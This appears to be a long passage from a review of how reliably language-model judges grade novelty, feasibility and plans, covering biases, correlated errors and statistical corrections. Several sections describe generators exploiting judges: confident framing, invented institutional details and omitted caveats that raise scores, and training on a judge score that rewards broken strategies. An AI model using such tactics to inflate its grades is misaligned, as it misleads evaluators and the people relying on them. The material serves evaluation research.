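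A researcher can check whether a judge uses the prior work at all, without knowing how novel any proposal is. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, keep a paper fixed and change the pool of earlier work around it. They write s(P, C) for the novelty score of paper P against pool C. If they add a copy of the paper to the pool, the score should fall:

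s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

Liu and Zhai test whether each change to the comparison pool moves the novelty score in the right direction for most papers. The score should fall when they add a paraphrase of the paper or move the pool later in time. It should rise when they replace the pool with work from another field or remove the papers that the paper cites. Liu and Zhai treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a judge could pass all of them and still grade novelty badly.

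Agreement with reviewers is not enough to show that a system judges novelty reliably. RAG-Novelty, an earlier system, gives a language model a paper and a summary of similar papers, then has it rate the paper. On 200 ICLR papers from the two extremes of reviewers' scores for technical novelty, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those scores, while no other system exceeded 0.18. When Liu and Zhai replaced each summary with one written for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The system had apparently predicted the reviewers' scores from the title and abstract alone. It also failed to detect an exact copy of the paper it was rating when the pool of comparison papers contained one.

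Liu and Zhai argue that the judge was detecting general quality. Reviewers' novelty scores in this sample almost determined whether the conference accepted a paper, and the correlation disappeared when only accepted papers were considered. The swapped summaries are better evidence than this second finding, because nearly all the accepted papers came from the high-novelty group, which left little difference in novelty to detect.

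The same problem could affect Sternlicht and colleagues' human-only pairs, since the novel papers also had top ratings and the others had poor ones. A judge could choose correctly in many pairs by recognizing the better paper. Its accuracy would then be a poor measure of how well it judges novelty, though this wouldn't weaken the finding that its verdicts change with the wording.

In Liu and Zhai's tests, simpler systems that measure the distance between texts detected nearly every full copy, but they were less reliable when the overlap was spread across several papers. When the researchers paraphrased a quarter of a paper's claims and inserted each into a different earlier paper, the novelty scores from two of these systems fell for only 66 and 53 percent of the papers. A lower score is reasonable for such a paper, but outright rejection may not be, since the combination of claims can still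 be new.

The copy test would also work for strategies. A researcher could add a reworded description of hidden-city ticketing to the list of known cases and have the judge grade the strategy again. If the novelty grade doesn't fall, the judge is not using the list. The result is harder to interpret when the strategy was in the judge's training data, because the first grade may already have been low.

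### Plans judged with and without a reference answer

Extra evidence helped much more with judging whether a plan would work than with judging whether it was new. The tax study could not separate the benefit of having a known answer from the benefit of grading a shorter text. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the evidence. Its plans are sequences of steps in which an AI agent uses software tools to complete a task.

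Gemini 3 Pro judged 720 plans that people had already marked as correct or faulty. It agreed with the human labels 92.2 percent of the time when it also saw a reference plan known to work, and 80.8 percent of the time when it did not. The counts below are calculated from the model's published precision and recall, and the kappas are calculated from those counts.

| | With a reference plan | Without one |
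|---|---|---|
| Correct plans approved | 401 of 413 | 371 of 413 |
| Faulty plans approved | 44 of 307 | 96 of 307 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Without a reference, the judge approved 31 percent of the faulty plans, compared with 14 percent with one. It also rejected more of the good plans, so the lack of a reference made it less accurate, not just more lenient.

A reference plan does not make up for a weaker judge. Even with the reference, Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments matched people's on only 78.6 percent of the plans, slightly less than Gemini's did without one.

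A judge given a reference solution might reject good plans just because they differ from it, which would make the judge useless for finding new strategies. Sun and colleagues stated in the judge's prompt that the reference was only one possible solution, and tested the judge on 54 valid plans that used a different approach. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 50 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for agreement is about 82 to 97 percent, so the judge was clearly not just checking whether plans matched the reference, though it may still be somewhat harsher on unusual ones.

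The researchers who provided the human labels had also checked the reference plans. They may have shared the reference's assumptions, which would exaggerate the reference's benefit. The plans are also easier to judge than a business or tax strategy because the prompt lists every tool and what it does, the judge can assume the tools work as described, and no court or competitor responds.

Models often fail to detect that a task lacks something essential. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models tasks for which no valid plan existed. The models refused 60 to 80 percent of the tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 6 to 65 percent of those that depended on unavailable information. The models were writing plans rather than judging them, but a judge without a reference has to detect the same gaps.

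Sun and colleagues tested whether the judge's criticism of a plan improved the results of an agent carrying it out. Gemini 3 Pro compared each plan with hidden information about a correct solution and described the plan's faults without revealing the answer. The model that wrote the plan then revised it once. Agents did better with the revised plans in all six combinations of model and test environment. The criticism therefore probably identified real faults, although the experiment had no comparison group that revised its plans without criticism.

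The plans' grades improved much more than their results when an agent carried them out. For GPT-4o in one environment, the share of plans graded correct rose from 61.5 to 84.5 percent, while the execution score rose from 79.2 to 83.3 out of 100. The two scales measure different things, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But the plans were revised in response to criticisms based on the same list of errors used in grading, which gave them an advantage in grading that they didn't have in execution.

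## Biases that push scores in one direction

Averaging several grades reduces random errors but not a bias, which moves all grades of a certain kind in the same direction. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges often agreed with people but were also influenced by an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it. Later experiments usually test for such a bias by keeping a text's content fixed and changing something that shouldn't affect the grade.

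### Leniency

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how leniently language models grade explanations of payment risk, rather than strategies. Five models each wrote a text describing five levels of risk that merchants pose to a payment network. Each model then graded all five texts, including its own, on a ten-point scale that covered accuracy, reasoning, consistency, completeness and practical use. Twenty-six payments-industry experts graded the same texts without knowing which model wrote which.

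When the judges knew who had written each text, their grades averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts' and were higher in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and text. The table separates the grades models gave themselves from those they got from the other four models, which are calculated from the published differences.

| Text written by | Experts' grade | Other four models' grade | Model's own grade |
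|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.39 | 9.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 9.13 | 8.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 8.57 | 9.34 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 8.37 | 9.08 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.31 | 8.52 |

The other four models ranked the texts in the same order as the experts but graded every one higher, by 0.42 points on average, so most of the leniency does not come from models favouring their own work. On the ten-point scale, the experts' grades for the best and worst texts differed by only 1.15 points, and the average excess is more than a third of that range. With a pass mark of 8.3, the experts would pass two texts and the other models all five.

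Leniency does the most harm when the text being judged is bad, and we can't tell from five good texts how a judge treats bad ones. The approvals of broken tax strategies are better evidence of that. Some judges are not lenient, and Vasu and colleagues' critic was harsh.

A researcher can't detect shared leniency by comparing judges with one another. Write s_i for the grade that judge i gives a text, and compare it with the average of the other n − 1 judges:

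d_i = s_i − (sum of the other judges' grades) / (n − 1)

If every judge's scores rise by one point, both terms in d_i rise by one and d_i stays the same. Wang and colleagues also prove that the judges' differences for any text add up to zero, so one judge can look generous only if another looks harsh. These differences can therefore mislead. For example, GPT-5.1 graded its own text 0.33 points below the other models' average, which looks like a bias against its own text, but its grade was only 0.01 points below the experts' average.

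### The order of two strategies

A judge that compares two strategies may prefer one because of where it appears in the prompt. A test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reveals this bias, although the researchers ran it to find out whether the model that wrote SocioHack's strategies could predict the simulator's scores. They made 441 pairs, each with one strategy that had earned points and one that had not, both written for the same prompt. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to say which strategy the simulator would score higher. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

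| | Successful strategy first | Successful strategy second |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the first strategy | 291 | 258 |
| Model chose the second strategy | 150 | 183 |
| Correct | 66.0% | 41.5% |

Averaging the model's accuracy over the two orders separates its ability from the effect of position. If a is its accuracy without any position effect and b is the amount that position adds or subtracts, then a + b = 66.0 and a − b = 41.5, so a is about 53.7 percent and b is about 12.2 points. The model was barely better than chance at predicting the score, and position affected its answers much more than the strategies' success did.

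The judge chose the first strategy in 549 of 882 answers, or 62 percent. If a researcher always put her own system's strategy first and a rival's second, her system would win about 62 percent of comparisons even if the two were equally good.

A stricter approach keeps only the verdicts that stay the same after the swap. This removes the position effect but doesn't make the judge accurate. The model must have chosen whichever strategy came first in both orders on at least 108 pairs (291 − 183), which leaves at most 333 pairs with a consistent verdict. If it was consistent on all 333, it was right on 183 of them, or 55 percent.

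The model in this test was a version of Qwen3 from 2025, and newer judges can be much steadier, as GPT-5.4 was in Sternlicht and colleagues' study. But swapping the order can't correct a bias that comes from the text. A judge that prefers longer strategies will choose the longer one in either position and appear consistent.

### Polish and confident framing

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a text's presentation affects its grade. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in twelve ways, each version strengthening or weakening one of six features. They told the models to keep the methods, results and findings the same. Five models then reviewed the papers without knowing which versions were rewrites. The table gives the average change from the original paper's overall rating, on a scale that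 goes up to 10.

| Feature | Strengthened | Weakened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on how results compare | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Elaborate vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

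Elaborate wording had almost no effect on scores. Scores depended on how strongly a paper made its claims, and caution about novelty lowered a paper's score more than assertiveness raised it. A strategy writer who admits that a plan resembles an existing one could therefore score lower than a writer who leaves that out.

Some of the effect may be legitimate. The rewriting models could change captions and tables, so a rewrite that emphasized a paper's comparisons may have made real evidence easier to find. Almost all rewrites also tended to raise low initial ratings and lower high ones. A noisy judge would produce this pattern just by grading the same paper twice, so the gap between the strengthened and weakened versions is a better measure than either version's change from the original rating.

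The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.5 strengthened all six features at once, GPT-5 mini raised its ratings by 0.12 on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its by 0.14. A researcher can't subtract a fixed amount for confident writing without testing the judge she uses.

Li and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that told the judges not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It lowered the average rating by 1.36 points, but the gap for emphasis on results was 0.72, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary prompt. A stricter prompt can therefore lower scores without reducing the effect of polish.

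### How much style affects feasibility

Reviews of whole papers don't grade feasibility separately. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a separate feasibility grade on 600 research ideas taken from published papers. A language model wrote 15 versions of each idea, some with only the style changed and others with the substance weakened or improved. The style changes included adding words, expressing more confidence, stressing novelty and describing a grand vision.

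Their style index compares the grade for a restyled idea with the grade for a neutral paraphrase. The published formula also subtracts the grade for a plain version from both, but this cancels out, leaving

style index = average of |restyled grade − paraphrase grade|

Across four general-purpose judges, the index was 1.185 for clarity, 0.702 for feasibility and 0.566 for all five qualities together. If the five count equally, the index averaged about 0.31 for the other three (novelty, significance and rigour), so feasibility grades were more than twice as sensitive to style as those three were on average.

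The index ignores the direction of each change, so it doesn't show that confident or elaborate writing makes an idea look more feasible. It also counts random variation, so a judge whose grades vary slightly each time will have a positive index even if style doesn't affect them. The restyled versions weren't always equivalent either. In the pairs people checked, the most heavily promoted versions kept the same perceived quality only 82.5 percent of the time.

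Ji and colleagues then compared strong ideas in plain language with weak ideas in persuasive language. The strong idea got the higher grade 55.4 percent of the time, but ties counted as failures, so the weak idea did not necessarily win the remaining comparisons. Without background literature, Llama-3.1-8B graded the strong idea higher only 1 percent of the time. Many of its failures may have been ties, because it also almost never distinguished improved ideas from plain ones. Qwen3.5-4B, an even smaller model, chose correctly 94 percent of the time under the same conditions.

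Restyling also changed which ideas made the shortlist, replacing an average of 4.6 percent of the top five and 15.9 percent of the top 30. Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before grading made little difference, raising the 55.4 percent figure to 57.1 percent.

The effect of length alone is less certain. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a bias of 10 to 20 percent in favour of longer answers, but takes the range from earlier work and doesn't define the percentage. Ji and colleagues included a wordier version of each idea, but their average combines it with other styles. Length is also hard to isolate in a strategy, because the extra words may contain a step the plan needs.

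### Invented details and cited authorities

A feasibility judge has to decide whether the actor can take each step, so it has a reason to lower the grade if a plan leaves a practical question open. An invented form, office or fee appears to answer the question. A judge that can't look up the detail can check only that the plan contains an answer.

For example, hidden-city ticketing normally works only with hand luggage. Suppose a generated plan adds, "Ask for Form SC-2 at the desk, which releases your bag at the connection," but no such form exists. A judge that treats the form as real will wrongly classify the plan as workable for passengers with checked bags.

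Confident prose can have a similar effect by removing reminders of what might go wrong. Shortening "If customs accepts the classification, the parts enter free" to "The parts enter free" hides the plan's dependence on a customs decision from the judge without reducing the risk.

These mechanisms are inferences. The experiments show that style changes feasibility grades for research ideas and that cautious claims lower overall ratings for papers. None of them tested whether adding invented institutional details to an otherwise unchanged strategy affects its feasibility grade.

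The SocioHack results point in the opposite direction, so they don't fill this gap. On the historical rules, EvoPrompt's strategies had the highest average severity (how much harm a strategy would do), at 2.95 out of 4, compared with 1.93 for the trained model. They also had the lowest feasibility, at 1.91. The paper attributes the high severity to hallucinated institutional detail, which it infers from the low feasibility grades. This explanation fits the synthetic rules less well, because EvoPrompt scored slightly higher than IterPrompt on feasibility there (2.13 against 2.04).

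If the explanation is right, the judge detected many of the invented details and lowered the score for them. That is plausible for "biometric mimicry", but an ordinary-looking form number is much harder to catch, and any invented detail the judge missed would have raised the feasibility score. A direct test could give the judge three versions of the same plan: one without the detail, one with a real detail and one with a false detail of the same length. If the false detail raised the grade as much as the real one, the judge would be rewarding detail without checking it.

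Citations present the same difficulty. A plan that cites a court ruling should get a higher grade if the ruling exists and supports the plan, so only an increase for a false or irrelevant citation counts as bias. The size of this bias for strategies is unknown. Wang and colleagues' payment-risk study is loosely comparable because it tested whether knowing a text's author changed the grade. On average, the judges scored 0.46 points higher than the experts with the models' names and 0.43 points higher without them. However, the texts without names had labels such as "Expert 4", which may also have lent them some authority.

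### Preference for a model's own writing

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. A judge may also grade its own work highly because the work is good, so researchers test for this bias by comparing its grade with those that other judges or experts give the same text.

Early work looked for a general preference among models for their own writing, and Panickssery and colleagues linked it in 2024 to a model's ability to recognize that writing. Later measurements vary widely between models. In *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38 to +90 percent on Arena Hard, a public test set, and from −21 to +56 percent on the researchers' own questions. Negative values mean that a judge underrated its own output.

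The payment-risk study also found that models differed in how they graded their own text. Compared with the average of the other four judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own text 0.77 points higher and Grok 4 graded its own 0.71 points higher, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded theirs about 0.3 points lower. If each model had graded only its own text, Gemini's would have moved from third place to first and GPT-5.1's from second to fourth. Letting strategy generators grade themselves could distort their ranking in a similar way.

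Hiding author names reduced these biases by about a quarter on average and reversed none of them. Much of the bias therefore doesn't depend on telling the judge who wrote the text. The judge may detect its own style, or it may apply the same criteria when it writes and when it grades. The second possibility is more worrying for feasibility, because a model that lacks information about a filing deadline will leave it out of its plan and then miss the omission when grading. Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model has the missing information.

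*Who Judges Matters* also cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's wording is to a model. If judges give higher scores to wording that is more predictable to them, they may favour machine-written strategies in general over those written by people. This would distort comparisons between human and generated plans even if the judge had written neither.

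In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues had four older models suggest uses for everyday objects in about five words each, such as a cotton-swab mop for dollhouses. The models then graded all the suggestions for creativity, which the prompt defined as being both unexpected and practical, and didn't favour their own. This is weak evidence about strategies that run to several pages, since very short texts may leave little style to recognize.

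Apparent favouritism towards models from the same company also needs a comparison with outside judges. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 rated papers that Opus 4.8 had strengthened in all six ways 0.33 points higher than papers that GPT-5.5 had strengthened. Opus probably wrote more persuasive versions, rather than benefiting from Sonnet's preference for another Anthropic model, because Qwen 3.5 Flash also favoured the Opus versions by 0.38 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini favoured them by 0.35.

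Liu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to defend their choice of Qwen3.6-27B as the judge of IdeaScientist, whose agents run on the same model. They report that Qwen's excess preference for its own family was negligible, and smaller than Claude's. In their main results, which fit this claim, the judge gave the untrained agents 77.7 points when they ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.5 when they ran on Qwen. But the judge could still have favoured Qwen, since an unbiased judge might have found a larger gap. The blind human comparisons don't settle the question either, because all the systems compared ran on the same underlying model.

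### Errors that a panel shares

A researcher may try to remove these biases by using several judges. Suppose each of three judges wrongly approves 20 percent of infeasible strategies, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will approve an infeasible strategy with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so the panel roughly halves the error rate. All three will approve it only 0.8 percent of the time, which would make a unanimous approval strong evidence.

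Now suppose that the judges make the same mistake. All three approve hidden-city ticketing on a round trip because none of them accounts for the airline cancelling the flight home. If they share all their errors in this way, the panel approves 20 percent of infeasible strategies, the same share as a single judge, and every wrong approval is unanimous.

Real panels lie between these extremes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

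n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 on a labelling task, which makes the nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Adding judges of the same sort helps very little. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand of them would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

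Choosing more varied judges doesn't necessarily remove the errors they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. These judges worked on general tasks, so the figure for strategies could be higher or lower.

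Treating every vote as independent makes results look too certain. If ten such judges each compare 100 pairs of strategies, they produce 1,000 votes. With a win rate near 50 percent, the margin of error would be about 3 points if the votes were independent. If the panel is equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, the margin is about 5 points, so a win rate of 54 percent is not enough to show that one system is better.

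Even this correction leaves out leniency. The formula describes errors that vary from one item to another, whereas a constant excess moves every grade by the same amount. The average grade from a panel can be written as

average grade = quality + shared error + average of the private errors

and adding judges shrinks only the last term. In the payment-risk study, averaging all five judges would still have left the grades 0.46 points above the experts'.

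Shared errors also affect how researchers choose a judge. Liu and colleagues supported their choice of Qwen3.6-27B partly by showing that it agreed strongly with the consensus of four other models. A judge that detected the cancelled flight home when the other four missed it would have scored worse on this test. They also compared judges with two human experts on 50 proposals, which avoids that problem. The best three judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, while the two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other. A third expert's scores would be expected to correlate at about 0.63 with that average, slightly higher than any of the judges' scores did.

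## Correcting judge scores and selecting strategies with them

Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove leniency that they all share. A researcher can correct for this leniency by measuring it on strategies that experts have labelled. The correction gives a better estimate of how many strategies in a batch work, but it doesn't show which ones.

### From a pass rate to the share that works

Suppose a judge approves or rejects each strategy in a batch. Write w for the share of strategies that work, t for the judge's true-positive rate (the share of working strategies it approves) and f for its false-positive rate (the share of broken strategies it approves). The judge approves some working strategies and some broken ones, so its pass rate is

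p = w·t + (1 − w)·f

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = w(t − f), and therefore

w = (p − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

In the tax study, o3 called 35 of 36 working strategies viable, and 12 of 36 broken ones. If it has the same error rates on a batch of 1,000 strategies, and one in ten works, the results would be:

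| | o3 approves | o3 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy works | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Strategy doesn't work | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Total | 397 | 603 | 1,000 |

Suppose 10 percent of a batch of strategies work, and a judge approves 97.2 percent of the working strategies and 33.3 percent of the others. The judge then passes about 40 percent of the batch, but only about 24 percent of the approved strategies work. The correction gives (0.397 − 0.333) / (0.972 − 0.333), or about 10 percent, which matches the true share. With these error rates, the raw pass rate overestimates the share of strategies that work unless more than about 92 percent of them do.

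This calculation treats o3's two rates as exact, although each comes from only 36 strategies. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this, and here it runs from 0 to about 28 percent. The approximate variance behind it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + w²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

where n is the number of strategies judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of broken and working strategies used to measure the rates. The three terms in the top line come to about 0.0002, 0.0050 and 0.00001, so about 95 percent of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Running the judge on another thousand strategies would barely narrow the interval, but testing it on more broken strategies would. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

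### How many labels the estimate needs

If experts label a random sample from the batch, the share of the sample that works is already an unbiased estimate. Prediction-powered inference starts from that estimate and uses the judge to adjust it:

w = experts' share in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate in the batch − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose experts label 100 of the 1,000 strategies and find that 12 work. The judge approved 43 of those 100 but only 39.7 percent of the whole batch, so the sample probably contains slightly too many good strategies. The weight λ controls how far to adjust for this. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, about 0.24 with o3's rates when one strategy in ten works. The estimate becomes 12 + 0.24 × (39.7 − 43), or 11.2 percent. If the judge's approvals are unrelated to whether strategies work, λ falls to zero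 and the estimate remains the experts' 12 percent.

The next table shows roughly how many expert labels on randomly chosen strategies each method needs for a 95 percent interval of ±5 points. The figures assume o3's error rates and a very large number of judged strategies.

| | One strategy in ten works | Half of the strategies work |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 140 | 380 |
| PPI++ | 120 | 210 |
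| Correction formula | 760 | 470 |

The correction formula needs more labels than estimating the success rate from the labels alone, because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates, not to count how many of the labelled strategies work. It makes sense when the error rates come from an earlier batch and new labels aren't available. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an interval shorter than 10 points takes about 200 labels, but the corrected rate is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval.

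PPI++ saves more when the judge's verdicts track the experts' more closely. It saves 45 percent when half the strategies work but only 15 percent when one in ten does, because most of the judge's approvals are false in that case.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that aims to get more from a small number of labels. It searches for the values of w, t and f that make all the observed verdicts most probable. For example, the probability that a labelled strategy works and gets approved is w·t, and the probability that an unlabelled strategy gets approved is p. With few labels, an unrestricted search can settle on implausible error rates, so the method limits t and f to ranges calculated from the labels. If the judge approved 30 of 90 broken strategies, f must lie between about 28 and 39 percent.

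On tests involving toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods including PPI++. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, matching those maximum reductions by adding labels would take about 10 and 43 percent more of them. The paper doesn't give a minimum number of labels. If a range for the judge's error rate excludes the true rate, running the judge on more strategies won't remove the resulting bias.

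### When the strategies come from another generator

The correction formula still works if the share of good strategies changes, but not if the judge's error rates change. Tax experts had deliberately broken the strategies used to measure o3's false-positive rate, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect. If only 10 percent of a new generator's strategies work, and o3 approves 45 percent of the broken ones rather than 33 percent, the generator's pass rate rises to 50 percent. Correcting that pass rate with the old error rates gives an estimate of 26 percent.

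*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison between two models. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. t − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other model, but the judge's raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased that apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

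A shared correction can mislead even when the judge's error rates look similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in the judge's error rates was within the margin of error. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. A researcher who wants to know which of two generators writes more workable strategies therefore needs expert labels for both.

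### Whose standard the judge should match

These methods treat the experts' labels as correct, but experts disagree with each other, and their grades drift over time. A researcher can fit a judge to the pooled grades of several experts or to the grades of just one.

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge using PBIG-DATA, a set of about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas. Language models had written the ideas from patents in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry. Before grading an idea, each judge received up to nine other ideas with scores. The personalized judge received scores from the expert it was meant to match, and the aggregate judge received scores from other experts.

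The table shows the share of each expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half. Random ranking would give about 50 percent. The second column gives the lowest and highest agreement among the experts across the three fields, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where zero means agreement no better than chance.

| | Agreement among experts | Aggregate judge | Personalized judge |
|---|---|---|---|
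| Innovativeness | 0.33 to 0.47 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 to 0.24 | 66% | 64% |
| User need | −0.23 to 0.05 | 61% | 62% |
| Specificity | −0.11 to 0.06 | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | −0.40 to −0.03 | 46% | 62% |
| Market size | −0.31 to 0.48 | 49% | 67% |

The aggregate judge did better on innovativeness, where the experts consistently showed some agreement. Pooling their scores probably averages out some of the noise in each person's grades. On technical validity, which asks whether the patented technology could support the product, the experts didn't share a standard, and only examples from the same expert helped. But when Hirota and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5 mini, neither version agreed with the experts on technical validity better than chance.

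The low agreement on technical validity has two likely causes besides different opinions. Alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement, and experts skipped this question for ideas they found too vague, which left a narrower range of ideas to grade. Hirota and colleagues argue that experts agree more when they only have to pick out the better ideas. As evidence, they take pairs of experts and divide the number of ideas both placed above the median by the number at least one did. The result for technical validity was 0.33 to 0.50, but two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would get about 0.33, so the evidence is weak.

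Fitting a judge to a panel seems reasonable for novelty, but for feasibility it matters more who will use the grade. A judge fitted to a company's own tax lawyer can predict which plans she would sign, but it will also copy her mistakes.

### Why an accurate average can still select badly

A good estimate of how many strategies work doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. Rescaling the individual scores doesn't help either if their order stays the same. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that this kind of rescaling raised judges' correlation with reference scores by about 23 percent but had almost no effect on which answers they selected.

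A simple model shows how much selection depends on the judge's correlation with true quality. Measure both scores and quality in standard deviations from their averages, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

quality = r × score + a remainder unrelated to the score

The highest of 100 scores is expected to be about 2.5. The remainder averages zero, so the expected quality of the top-scored strategy is 2.5r. With r = 0.35, the upper limit for the judges in Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists, this is about 0.9. A strategy at that level is better than about four fifths of the batch. This improves on a random pick, but a perfect judge's top choice would have an expected quality of 2.5. The top score also overstates the strategy's quality, because a high score partly reflects error in the strategy's favour.

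How well a judge helps a user choose between strategies depends on how closely its scores correlate with reference scores among those strategies. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and compared its scores with reference scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

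A test that mixes strategies for many regulations can inflate a judge's correlation in the same way if some regulations are easier to get around than others.

Ties also hurt selection. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave equal scores to 67 percent of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg had the judge compare pairs directly, choosing between two answers achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement, up from 21 percent. The 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised both figures. With a fixed budget, though, comparing every pair in groups of four did worse than scoring each answer separately.

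### Training a generator on the score

Training on a judge's score, unlike selecting with it, changes the strategies that the generator writes. The score can rise because the strategies improve or because they exploit the judge's errors. If a judge rewards invented form numbers, training makes them more common, and the correlation measured before training may no longer apply. Landesberg didn't test training, so the size of this effect is uncertain here, but training on a simulator's score in SocioHack did produce strategies that earned points without using any loophole.

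The correction formula can hide the problem. Suppose one strategy in ten still works after training, but o3 now approves 60 percent of the broken ones. Its pass rate rises from 40 to 64 percent, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate that 48 percent of the strategies work. The researcher would conclude that training had made working strategies almost five times as common, when it had only made the broken ones more convincing. Fresh expert labels after each round of training would reveal this, as would a check that wasn't used in training.

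A judge that gives many ties causes a different problem. Training methods that compare several outputs for the same prompt use the differences in their scores to update the generator, so equal scores provide no training signal.

### Yes-or-no checklists

A judge can answer narrow questions more reliably than it can grade a whole plan. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) tested this on plans for machine learning research. A language model turned each of 200 conference papers into a short description of its idea and a list of yes-or-no questions about what a sound plan should contain. For a paper on bypassing a model's safeguards, one question was whether the plan defines a way to measure how useful the model's answers remain afterwards.

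Two people answered the questions for 30 generated plans and agreed 88.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.768). A third person settled their disagreements. The best judge, GPT-5, had an F1 score of 0.937 against the final answers. That is much better than most results for open grading, but all five judges gave too many yes answers. About 8 percent of GPT-5's yes answers were wrong, compared with about 26 percent for GPT-5 mini.

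These questions mostly test whether a plan includes something rather than whether it is feasible. A tax plan could pass the question "Does it address how the authorities will classify the transaction?" with a legally wrong answer. The questions also come from one published paper, so a good plan with a different approach could lose points. For strategies, a checklist works best when someone can look up the answer to each question, such as whether the plan names the actor, states the cost and cites a rule that exists.

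Checklists also make it easy to use a misleading measure of reliability called KR-20. This coefficient comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, and it rises when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. Researchers can calculate it from the judge's verdicts without any expert labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that KR-20 reflects the answers at least as much as the judge.

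Zhu constructed short science answers and decided in advance which of ten required claims each contained, so the correct verdicts were known. On 180 of these answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so a low KR-20 does not show that a judge is unreliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

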